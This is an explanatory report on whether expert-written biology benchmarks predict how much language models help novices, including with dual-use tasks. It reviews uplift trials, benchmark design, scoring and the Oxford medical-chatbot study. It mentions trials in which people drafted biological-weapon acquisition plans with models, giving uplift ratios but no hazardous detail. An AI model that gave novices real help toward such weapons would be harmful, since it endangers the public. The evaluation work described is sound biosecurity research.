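# Expert-written knowledge benchmarks and how useful language models are to novices

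## The question, its terms and the argument at issue

Expert-written knowledge benchmarks are sets of questions that specialists write to test a language model's knowledge of their field. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a question or an instruction; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In biology, the best models now outscore specialists on tests of factual knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Readers often take a high score as a sign of what an untrained person could achieve with the model's help. If they are right, that would be good for students and self-taught researchers, but worrying wherever the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon.

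Two studies from February 2026 seem to disagree about that further step. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with access to models outscored experts on three of the four sets of biology questions that had expert scores. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found no significant gain from access to models in a real laboratory. There, 5.2% of novices with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

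Differences in what the studies measured can explain only part of why their results differ. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, offers this explanation, arguing that models help with finding information, reasoning and planning, while physical execution remains hard. But in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had picked those models for their high scores on biology benchmarks. Models with high scores can therefore still give novices poor advice, and claims about what a score implies need care.

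### Terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Several of the biology benchmarks consist of *multi-select questions*, which present a list of true and false statements and count an answer as correct only if it selects exactly the true ones. With five statements there are 32 possible selections, so blind guessing succeeds about 3% of the time. The *expert baseline* is the score that trained specialists reach on the same questions under stated conditions. A short time limit or a ban on looking things up will lower this score, so the conditions should be reported with it.

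A *novice* is a person with little or no training in the field. Eligibility rules differ between studies, so a novice can be a biology undergraduate with hardly any laboratory experience or a philosophy graduate.

The *standalone score* is what a model scores when a researcher gives it the test questions directly. The *assisted score* is what a person scores when working with the model. Published benchmark results for models are nearly always standalone scores.

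*Uplift* means how much better people do with a model than comparable people do without it. The comparison group usually has the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, insist on this because comparing against people with no resources would credit the model with help that a search engine already provides. They recommend testing three conditions on the same tasks: people without the model, the model without people, and the two together. It has become harder to keep the comparison group from using language models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines now show machine-written answers and that participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours.

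Some organisations define "uplift" differently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the competing definitions. RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI; the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, meant help to bad actors with harmful tasks; and OpenAI has used the term for the difference between one version of a model and the next, with no human participants involved. Under OpenAI's usage, a rise in a benchmark score would itself be uplift, which would settle this report's question by definition.

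*In silico* work takes place entirely on a computer. *Wet lab* work is physical laboratory work with biological material. Answering a written question about a failed wet lab experiment is in silico work.

Studies express uplift in two ratios that are easy to confuse. Suppose that 20 of 100 novices succeed with the internet alone and 40 of another 100 succeed with a model. The *risk ratio* is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, which is 40% over 20%, or 2. The *odds ratio* compares odds instead, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds are 40 to 60 (0.67) with the model and 20 to 80 (0.25) without it, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. The odds ratio is always further from 1 when the success rates differ, but the two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare. If 2 in 100 succeed with the model and 1 in 100 without it, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio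 is 2.02.

Zhang and colleagues somewhat blur the distinction between odds ratios and risk ratios. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than the comparison group, but the interval they give is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is a risk ratio of roughly 3.5.

A person can gain a great deal from a model and still do worse than the model would alone. If the model in the example above solves 60 of the 100 tasks alone, the novices who reach 40 have doubled their success rate but still solve a third fewer tasks than the model. Vaccaro and colleagues use *synergy* only for the rarer case in which person and model together do better than either does alone.

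### The argument

The inference from a benchmark score to help for novices rests on five premises:

1. A high score shows that the model answers questions that experts pose.
2. A novice's own questions draw out equally good answers.
3. The novice can tell wrong answers from right ones.
4. The novice can carry out the advice.
5. The novice could not have got as far without the model.

The conclusion is that the model gives novices uplift.

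Hong and colleagues make explicit a point that usually goes unstated, that tests experts write in technical vocabulary are "often interpreted as predictors of utility for novices", although experts and novices use answers differently. An expert can ask a pointed question, fit the reply into work already under way and notice when the reply is wrong. A novice may lack the knowledge to do any of this, or even to know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference might explain their own result, but their trial did not include experts, so it could not test the hypothesis.

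Writing out the premises follows a rule that psychologists apply to tests of people. A score on an arithmetic test records how someone answered the questions on that test. Concluding that the person will manage as a bookkeeper requires further assumptions, which someone has to check. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the rule to machine learning: any inference from a benchmark score requires an explicit statement of the conditions under which it holds and an evaluation of whether those conditions are met.

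A benchmark directly tests only the first premise. The premise about a novice's own questions concerns *elicitation*, which means using prompts, follow-up questions, images or tools to get a model to show the ability it has. The author of a test question has already chosen the relevant facts and included them, but a novice whose experiment has failed must choose them alone and may leave out the one detail needed to diagnose the failure.

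Telling wrong answers from right ones is partly a matter of *reliance*, the extent to which a person follows the model's answer. Reliance is too high when people act on errors and too low when they discard good advice. *Calibration* is the match between how sure someone is and how often they are right; a person who feels certain about ten answers but is right about five is badly calibrated. The ability to tell wrong answers from right ones matters a good deal when a model is 80% accurate, but if a model never erred, novices would have no errors to detect, and only those who distrusted it would lose anything.

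Carrying out the advice may require *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to put into words and is usually acquired by practice or by watching others. People disagree about how much the need for it limits novices in a laboratory. The premise also covers simpler obstacles, such as a lack of time, equipment or patience.

The last premise is about people who do not have the model, so no test of the model can support it. If a novice could have found the same instructions in a video or a textbook, a correct answer from the model adds convenience and perhaps speed. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to measure the success of people with the model divided by the success of people without it, so the result depends partly on what people can do without the model. When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value. They treat that case as a sign that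 the model has made something newly possible, and as grounds for the highest level of scrutiny.

The argument can fail even if its conclusion is true. A model might help novices in ways that no knowledge test measures, for example by getting them started or keeping them from giving up. Evidence against one of the premises therefore weakens the benchmark score as a reason to believe in uplift, but it does not show that uplift is absent, which would require studying people.

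### How the losses multiply

None of the premises is simply true or false. Each holds to some degree, and an invented example shows how moderate losses add up. Suppose that a model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly in the experts' phrasing. When novices ask about the same problems in their own words, it is right 60% of the time. The novices accept 85% of the right answers and reject the others, and they carry out half of the accepted answers correctly. The share of problems that end in success is

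0.60 × 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.255,

or about 26%. The 80% does not enter the calculation, because the novices never ask the questions to which it applies.

Uplift is the difference between the 26% and the success rate of comparable novices who have only the internet. The model adds about 16 percentage points if those novices succeed 10% of the time, but only about one point if they succeed 25% of the time. Its benchmark score and the behaviour at every stage are the same in both cases.

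Suppose a newer model scores 95% on the benchmark, its accuracy on the novices' phrasing rises in proportion, from 60% to about 71%, and nothing else changes. The 15-point gain on the benchmark then raises the final success rate by only about 5 points, from 26% to 30%, which a trial with a hundred people would probably not detect.

The example simplifies in two ways. It counts a wrong answer only as a failure, though a novice who acts on one may also lose days and materials. Each percentage also covers only the cases that passed the previous stage, so a researcher could not simply multiply rates measured in separate experiments, on other questions or with other people.

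Small differences in accuracy matter more in long tasks. A benchmark question usually tests one step, while a project has many, and an error at any step can ruin the project. If a person has a 95% chance of getting each of ten independent steps right, they complete all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 90% per step, that falls to about 35%. An evaluator who saw only the single-step figures would call these two cases similar, even though their overall success rates differ by 25 points.

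### Why a score can also understate usefulness

People are more likely to complete all ten steps if they can retry the ones that fail. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success and each step allows two attempts, both attempts fail only 1% of the time. The chance of completing all ten steps then rises from 35% to about 90%. But people can retry a step only if they notice that it failed. Some failures are obvious at once, as when a program does not run, while others are noticed weeks later or never.

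Most benchmarks record a model's *single-shot* performance, marking one reply to each question. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a score could be too low as a guide to what people achieve with models, just as it could be too high, because people are not limited to one exchange. A person can converse for hours, report what went wrong, ask for an explanation and refine a plan. They can put the same question to several models, and where two disagree, even a novice who could not have spotted the mistake has a reason to look further. People also learn along the way, so their questions may be better in the second week than on the first day.

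Which tendency prevails probably depends on the task. Persistence helps more when feedback is quick and cheap. It helps much less when an attempt takes a week and a failed result does not reveal its cause, and the chain of losses is probably the better description of such tasks.

### Predictive validity

*Predictive validity* is how well a test score forecasts the outcome it is used to forecast. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes it as a form of criterion validity, which is the degree to which a score correlates with a measure outside the test. For AI systems, that measure is performance in real use. A university entrance examination has predictive validity if applicants with higher marks later do better in their courses. The examination does not have to resemble the courses for this to be true, and sound questions do not guarantee it.

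A benchmark can therefore be useful even if not all five premises hold. If novices always got only half of what a model could give them, whichever model they used, the standalone score would overstate their success but still rank the models correctly by how much they help.

Evidence that benchmarks are valid is generally thin. A 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, cited in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), found that only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measure the ability they are meant to measure. Correlations among benchmarks do not supply this evidence. Zhu compared 96 model configurations across twelve benchmarks and found that every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean of 0.79, so a score on one is a good guide to scores on the others. But all twelve are tests of models, and Zhu places the models' effects in the outside world beyond the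 scope of the analysis.

To test a benchmark's predictive validity for novices, a researcher would randomly assign comparable novices to one of several models with different scores or to the internet alone, and give everyone the same tasks. If novices with higher-scoring models succeed more often, the benchmark predicts how much a model helps similar people on similar tasks. If success does not vary with the score, the benchmark does not show which model helps more, though all the models might still help more than the internet alone. The scores have to be far enough apart, since the researcher would learn very little from five models scoring between 88% and 91%.

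Participants in both February studies could switch freely between several models, so neither study can show whether a higher-scoring model helped its users more than a lower-scoring one.

Economists have come closer, though they studied professionals. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators one of 13 models or none. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others, which suggests that a model's usefulness may depend on who uses it. A later experiment under the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), covered consulting, data analysis and management, and found that using a model released a year later was associated with about 8% less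 time per task. Better models helped more in both experiments, but "better" meant more training compute or a later release date, which are only proxies for a benchmark score.

The link looks weaker in studies of programmers, which used benchmark scores directly. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers worked for 35 minutes with models of different strength. Those with the weakest model completed the fewest tasks and those with the strongest completed the most, but large gaps in benchmark scores often made hardly any difference to how many tasks people completed.

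In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used an interruption in access to test whether a higher-scoring model helps developers get more done. In June 2026, an American export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users fell back on Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. Hua compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, measuring the share of proposed code changes that were merged into the project within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the data are compatible with no effect. Across five other releases, the estimated effect of switching to a newer model was −0.9 points, also with an interval that included zero.

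The outcome had little room to improve, though. Even before Fable 5 came out, nearly 93% of these developers' changes were merged within a week, and in a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% were merged by the person who wrote them. A better model might well have produced better code without raising the share merged. Developers are also not novices, and can repair a weaker model's mistakes.

No equivalent exists for novices in biology. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical model that would predict uplift from several benchmark scores at once, so that developers would need new human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast crosses a threshold. The model would have to be fitted to existing trials, but their table of public studies on harmful tasks has only nine entries, of which four lack a sample size and only two compare several models. In one of these two, on a virology task, people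 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 did 1.32, 1.82 and 1.97 times as well as people without a model. The ratios rise in order of release, which is consistent with more capable models helping more, but there are only three data points. Results for the same model also vary between trials. For drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic's report on Sonnet 3.7 gave a ratio of 2.1, while a later trial of the same model gave 1.5. That difference is larger than the one between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 on the virology task.

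## What expert-written benchmarks measure

Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting uplift from benchmark scores, which would work only if the scores reflected something a novice can use. How well they reflect this depends on what the questions require, what information comes with them and how examiners mark the answers.

### How specialists build a test

One example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025. Virologists write and review its questions, which cover laboratory methods and finding out why experiments failed. Some of this knowledge could be misused, but the writers leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the current version has 279 questions, of which 172 require an image and 107 are text only. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models (models whose parameters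 anyone can download), used the text questions to compare its model, Beam, with twelve others.

The questions are multi-select, with four to ten statements each. If Sᵢ is the set of true statements in question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set that the answerer selects, then the score over N questions is

(1/N) Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ],

where the term after the Σ is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they differ at all. A model that refuses to answer gets no credit, so a low score can come from a model's safety training as well as from gaps in its knowledge. Even the software that reads the answers can matter. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and Reflection AI had to remove it so that the scorer would not treat valid selections as missing.

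The expert baseline comes from virologists who answered questions in their own areas. This matching is necessary because someone who has spent a career on one group of viruses may never have used the methods that another group requires. According to Zhang and colleagues, the experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They scored 22.2% on average. On the 107 text questions in the current version, the expert average is 21.1%.

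### How four other tests differ

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) relies much more on recall. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes how academics and technical consultants first set out the stages through which someone might misuse biology, chemistry or computing. They then wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous parts, but not about the dangerous parts themselves. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The 2024 version had 4,157 four-option questions, each with one correct answer.

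Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine separate facts into a working sequence of steps. Similarly, a person can know what every tool in a workshop does without being able to build a chair.

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) also offers four options, but its questions require several steps of reasoning. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered only 34% correctly, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use the whole web. Unlike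 most benchmarks, GPQA therefore includes a measurement of how well capable outsiders do without a model.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers more of a biologist's daily work. Its tasks include finding results in the literature, reading figures and tables, looking up database entries and manipulating DNA sequences. Remembered facts are of little use for many of these tasks, because the answerer has to interpret a figure or sequence supplied with the question. Its protocol questions present laboratory instructions that contain a mistake, and the answerer has to work out what went wrong. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *LABBench2*, the paper introducing its successor, that LAB-Bench used multiple-choice answers because they were easier to grade.

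Humanity's Last Exam is the broadest of these tests, with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, and offered $500,000 in prizes. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options. The rest require a short answer that a grader can compare with the correct one. Some questions, especially in mathematics, require long chains of reasoning, while others depend on an obscure fact, such as how many tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports.

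A novice in a laboratory might need to ask about a failed experiment but not about a hummingbird's tendons, though the two questions may be equally hard. Of the five tests, VCT and the protocol questions in LAB-Bench come closest to what a novice might need to ask.

### How models score without a human user

Models had overtaken most specialists on VCT by spring 2025. Zhang and colleagues cite Götting and colleagues' finding that the leading model outscored 94% of the virologists, even within their own specialities. They also cite Justen's 2025 paper, *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*.

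The gap is now common among models that anyone can download. Besides VCT, Reflection AI used three related tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory knowledge, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with pathogens, and World-Class Biology contains research problems that require written answers. The expert figures for these three tests come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

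| Test | Text questions | Format | Expert reference | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 107 | Multi-select | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Multi-select | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Multi-select | 31% | 61% (Beam) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | Written answer | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

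Every model answered in a single turn, without tools such as web search. The comparison left out closed models, including the leading ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the best scores to date may well be higher.

Scores on WMDP are higher still. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that four open models scored between 78.1% and 86.4% on the biology questions and between 64.6% and 76.5% on the chemistry questions. Two of the four are programming models, which suggests that models now acquire this kind of knowledge through general training. Since even programming models score around 80% on the biology questions, those questions are no longer much help in identifying models that know an unusual amount about biology.

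Older scores on the other tests are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 scored 39% on the hardest part of GPQA when the test came out. Early in 2025, the best model Phan and colleagues tried on Humanity's Last Exam scored 13.4%, but they thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year.

Those first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low partly by design. Phan and colleagues tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went on to human reviewers. Such a filter also tends to raise the share of questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers one of them correctly appears to have failed. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 proposed questions have a wrong official answer and that models solve 80% of the other 980. The filter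 then keeps 196 sound questions and probably all 20 faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty questions from 2% to about 9%.

Human review should catch some errors, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. They later invited the public to report errors and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full.

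### What the question writer has already done

This invented question about a school laboratory experiment shows how much help a test question can contain: "A student measures how much light five solutions of blue food colouring absorb, each stronger than the last. The student has zeroed the instrument with water and used clean containers. The readings for the four weaker solutions lie on a straight line, but the reading for the strongest falls below that line. Which of the following statements are true?"

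- A. The strongest solution may absorb more light than the instrument can measure accurately.
- B. Diluting the strongest solution and measuring it again would help to test that explanation.
- C. The student forgot to zero the instrument.
- D. The result proves that food colouring loses its colour at high concentrations.
- E. The student should discard all five readings.

The correct answers are A and B. The question's writer has already noticed the problem and traced it to a single reading. A real student might never have thought to ask, because each of the five numbers is higher than the last, and nothing looks wrong unless the student knows that the points should lie on a line.

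The question's writer has also decided which facts matter. A student's notebook might record that the bottle of colouring was past its date, that some of the second solution spilled and that another group used the instrument halfway through. The question omits all of this. It does mention that the containers were clean and the instrument was zeroed, because these facts rule out other explanations. A student who did not know why they matter could easily leave them out when describing the problem to a model.

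The wording helps too. "Absorb" and "zeroed" are textbook terms, whereas the student might say that the machine gave a weird number for the dark one. Finally, the list contains both the explanation and the next step, so someone who would never have thought of diluting the solution only has to recognise that it is a good idea.

A test can be marked only if each question has one defensible answer. Phan and colleagues required contributors to write precise, unambiguous and solvable questions in correct technical terms, and prohibited open-ended ones. These rules are sensible for an examination, but each one requires the question writer to do a task that a novice with a real problem would have to do alone.

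The protocol questions help the answerer in another way, by revealing that the written instructions contain an error. For the new version of these questions, which follows the same approach as the original, Laurent and colleagues had experts take a working protocol and introduce an error that would clearly make the experiment fail. The question describes the failure and asks which error could have caused it. In a real laboratory, the instructions may be correct and the novice may have made an unrecorded mistake in following them.

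One experiment in *LABBench2* measures how much a model's accuracy depends on the examiner supplying the relevant material. Laurent and colleagues prepared about a hundred questions on figures in research papers and another hundred on tables. They tested models on each question with the figure or table itself, with the entire paper, and with neither, so that the model had to find the paper first. Accuracy was highest when the model received the figure or table, lower when it received the whole paper and lowest when it had to search, even though the answer required the same information each time. Searching for a paper is a different task from deciding which observations to report, so the experiment does not show how much a novice's incomplete description would reduce accuracy.

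### Guessing, partial knowledge and open questions

Blind guessing among four options with one correct answer succeeds 25% of the time, so part of a score can come from guessing. If a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at the rest, their expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, the outsiders' 34% on GPQA corresponds to knowing about 12% of the answers, and the experts' 65% to about 53%. These figures are probably too high, because people who can rule out one or two options guess better than chance.

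On VCT's multi-select questions, a blind guess has at most a 1 in 16 chance of being correct. Test-takers who recognise one true statement must still judge the others, whereas on a question with a single correct answer they could rule the others out.

All-or-nothing marking can make a moderate difference in knowledge look large. Suppose every VCT question had six statements, and someone judged each statement correctly with the same probability q, independently of the others. Their expected score would be q⁶. The experts' 21.1% would then correspond to judging about 77% of statements correctly, and the leading open model's 56.4% to about 91%. The model's score is 2.7 times as high as the experts', but it would judge only about 1.2 times as many statements correctly.

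The 91% is more relevant to a novice who wants to know whether one particular step was a mistake, while the all-or-nothing score may be a better guide for a novice who has to get several related judgements right before an experiment can work. Zhang and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, which counts how many statements a person would have to add to or remove from their selection to make it correct, and the novices with models did better on that as well.

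Options can also give an answer away. In the food colouring question, a practised test-taker who knew nothing about light could reject D because it claims a proof and E because it is so drastic. Researchers can check for this by showing a model the options without the question. If it still picks the right answer much more often than chance, part of its score comes from the way the options are written. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by altering the number of options. To allow for a lucky guess, they also accepted a multiple-choice question even if one model had answered it correctly. They accepted a short-answer question only if every model got it wrong.

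Without a list of explanations to choose from, the answerer has to produce one. For the food colouring question, a model would have to come up with the instrument's limit unprompted, and it might also mention dirty containers and a dilution mistake. Examiners must then decide whether three suggestions with one correct among them count as a right answer. Laurent and colleagues dealt with this by instructing models to name only the most important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. A novice who leaves out that instruction will get several suggestions and have to choose among them.

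Scores fall when tests move away from multiple choice, but the change in format may not explain the whole drop. Laurent and colleagues found that scores were 26 to 46 percentage points lower, depending on the model, on LAB-Bench's successor than on LAB-Bench for the types of task the two share. The newer test replaced most multiple-choice questions with open ones, but it also uses longer protocols and requires models to find documents and read files. Measuring the effect of format exactly would require asking the same questions in both forms with everything else unchanged.

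The models' lead over specialists does not seem to depend on multiple-choice questions. World-Class Biology has none, and the best open model still scored more than three times the expert reference. A weakness of that result is that Reflection AI had three language models mark the answers by majority vote, using expert-written rubrics, and all three were also among the models compared. The expert figure comes from SecureBio's separate evaluation, so any difference in how strictly the two sets of markers applied the rubrics would affect the size of the gap.

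### What it means to beat the experts

The virologists in the baseline failed almost four out of five questions about their own speciality. All-or-nothing marking explains part of this, and the working conditions probably explain more. They had half an hour at most and were not allowed to ask anyone, whereas a virologist with a failed experiment can go back to the notebook, run another control, ask a colleague who has used the method for years and think about the problem overnight.

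The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had up to 90 minutes for each VCT question, three to six times as long as the experts. When novices with models outscored experts, they therefore had the advantage of extra time as well as the model. Time alone cannot have been enough, because novices with the same 90 minutes and only the internet scored about 5%. But experts know what to look up and might have made much better use of another hour.

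The baseline favours the experts in one respect, because each expert answered only questions from their own area, while the models answered every question. A virologist who took the whole test would presumably score below 22%. The reference scores for the molecular biology and pathogen tests also come from questions matched to each expert's area, and Reflection AI notes that they do not show how any expert would do on the complete set.

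The selection of questions can also distort the comparison. Many developers report results only for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* explains, a question qualifies only if both of the experts who tried it were right and most of the outsiders were wrong. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also means that the experts who helped to select the questions necessarily have a perfect record on them. The 65% comes from the full set of 448, so comparing it with a model's Diamond score compares results on two different sets of questions.

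Some test makers are cautious about comparing model scores with human scores. Models have passed the human score on LAB-Bench's questions about planning DNA cloning, but Laurent and colleagues note that the human evaluation on those questions had caveats from the start.

For a novice, the more important limitation is that the baseline does not measure how well experts give advice. An expert helping a novice can walk over to the bench, ask what the novice did and notice something the novice never thought to mention. The test allows none of this because it gives the expert a finished description. A model that scores higher than experts under these conditions is better at answering written questions in a limited time, but not necessarily a better adviser.

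### The case for these tests

Despite these limitations, expert-written tests are cheaper to repeat than human trials. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, or roughly $50 per question, but anyone can now run it on a new model without recruiting participants. Reflection AI put 503 questions from four biology tests to 13 models three times each, producing nearly 20,000 answers. Most organisations could not collect that many answers from novices, at an hour or more per question.

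The tests can also be used to compare models if the differences are large enough. With 107 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 points, if the questions are treated as a sample of those virologists might have written. The 31-point gap between Beam and the experts on VCT is far outside that margin, but the 4-point gap between Beam and GLM-5.2 is within it. Rankings also vary between tests. Beam came first on the pathogen test, tied for third on VCT and came eighth on the other two, so a single biology score is a poor basis for choosing between similar models.

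VCT's questions focus on practical troubleshooting, which textbooks and papers often leave out. Novices using only the internet scored 5%, which suggests that the answers are hard to look up. A high VCT score is therefore better evidence that a model could help novices than a high score on facts they could have found in an encyclopaedia, because the model would be offering knowledge that a search engine does not.

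A low score may be the most informative result. If a model cannot answer when an expert has selected the facts, used the right terms and listed the answer among the options, it is unlikely to do better with a novice's incomplete account, unless refusals or poor prompting have held the score down. For several years, evaluators could use low scores to quickly identify models that needed no closer examination. Very few models can now be ruled out this way. In Reflection AI's comparison, all 13 models scored above the expert reference on both the molecular biology test and the pathogen test.

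## Framing the query

The questions in these tests are already written, whereas a novice with a real problem has to write their own. *Query framing* means turning a problem into something a model can usefully answer. It takes three abilities, any one of which a person can have without the others: *noticing* that there is something to ask, *describing* the details that matter, and *following up* with the right question after the model replies.

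The student with the blue food colouring could fail at noticing or describing, and would still have to follow up after managing both. If the model suggests diluting the strongest solution and measuring it again, the student will have a sixth measurement and must work out what to ask about it. Patients tend to be good at noticing because pain is hard to miss, but they may not realise they should mention a medicine they take every morning.

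Librarians knew long before chatbots existed that people may look for information before they understand what they need, or without the specialist terms to ask for it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites work on this problem from 1968 and 1982.

Prompt-writing technique, unlike framing, consists of general habits, such as giving clear instructions, splitting up a long request or telling the model to check its work, that an instructor can teach in an afternoon to people who know nothing about the subject. But advice to "include all the relevant details" helps only people who can tell which details are relevant. Novices could get around this by asking the model what other information would help, though how well that works depends on whether its questions cover the right details.

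### What patients left out

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* as a preprint in 2025 and later in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote ten medical scenarios with a group of doctors. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026). The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain, most without medical training, to work out what was wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

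When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Participants were about 60 percentage points less accurate than the models at diagnosis, but only about 12 points less accurate at choosing an action. The models were not very good at this themselves, so even a participant who described everything and followed the advice exactly would have chosen the right action only 56% of the time.

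The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely to find out what went wrong. Participants had often given incomplete or wrong information, and the models had sometimes given misleading or incorrect replies. *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a New York Times article published by CNA, reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to come from participants who entered too little information or left out the most relevant symptoms. One participant reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, although the missing details would probably have pointed it to gallstones.

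Two other participants had the same scenario, a brain haemorrhage, and both mentioned the headache, the stiff neck and the sensitivity to light. One described the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told this person to go to hospital. The other described a "terrible" headache, and the model advised lying down in a dark room. Doctors treat a headache worse than any the patient has had before as a warning sign in itself. Most other people take the two phrases to mean much the same thing, so they have no reason to choose between them carefully.

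Framing seems to account for roughly half of the loss. If that estimate rests on the 30 or so conversations, its margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so the true share could be a third or two thirds. The rest includes errors the models would have made anyway and cases in which a participant received the right suggestion but did not take it up. It is also debatable whether the participants are to blame for the missing details. Bean argues that a model should ask follow-up questions, as a doctor does, and that users should not have to know which symptoms to highlight.

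Bean and colleagues also compared the participants' results with the models' scores on medical exam questions and with conversations in which a language model played the patient. Neither predicted the failures they found with real people.

The study's design made framing a query easier than it usually is. Participants had the symptoms, medical history and lifestyle details in writing, and they knew there was something to ask, so the study did not test whether they would notice that themselves. However, the cases were invented. Ethan Goh, who leads a network at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, pointed out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. A worried patient might well write more, and could answer a follow-up question that the scenario did not cover.

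The models are also old. OpenAI has withdrawn the one that participants used and told the New York Times that its current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. That figure comes from the company's own data and is hard to interpret without the earlier rate. A rise from 2% to 12%, for example, would still leave most vague messages without one.

### Exam questions turned into conversations

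A medical scenario differs from a benchmark question in several ways at once, so the Oxford result alone cannot show how much the conversation matters. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested people on actual benchmark questions, using 396 on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. In the main study, 650 paid online workers each answered a few questions alone and then others with help from a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The researchers did not tell participants how to use the chatbot. They also put every question directly to both models, 50 times each.

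When the models were tested alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. The gap was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who first tried the question themselves. A buyer comparing the two models' standalone scores would therefore expect a much larger difference than users would get.

A model's standalone accuracy on a question was also a poor predictor of whether people using it would get that question right. The two accuracies correlated at only about 0.45, but the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if they had differed only by chance. The model's accuracy correlated even less, at about 0.27, with how much people improved on their unaided answers, the study's closest measure of uplift.

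About half of the apparent gap between the benchmark and real use came from how the benchmark collects answers, not from users. Benchmarks often make the model reply with a single letter, and scores obtained this way differed from users' scores by 21 points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the model answer freely and extracted its choice afterwards, the difference fell to 10 points.

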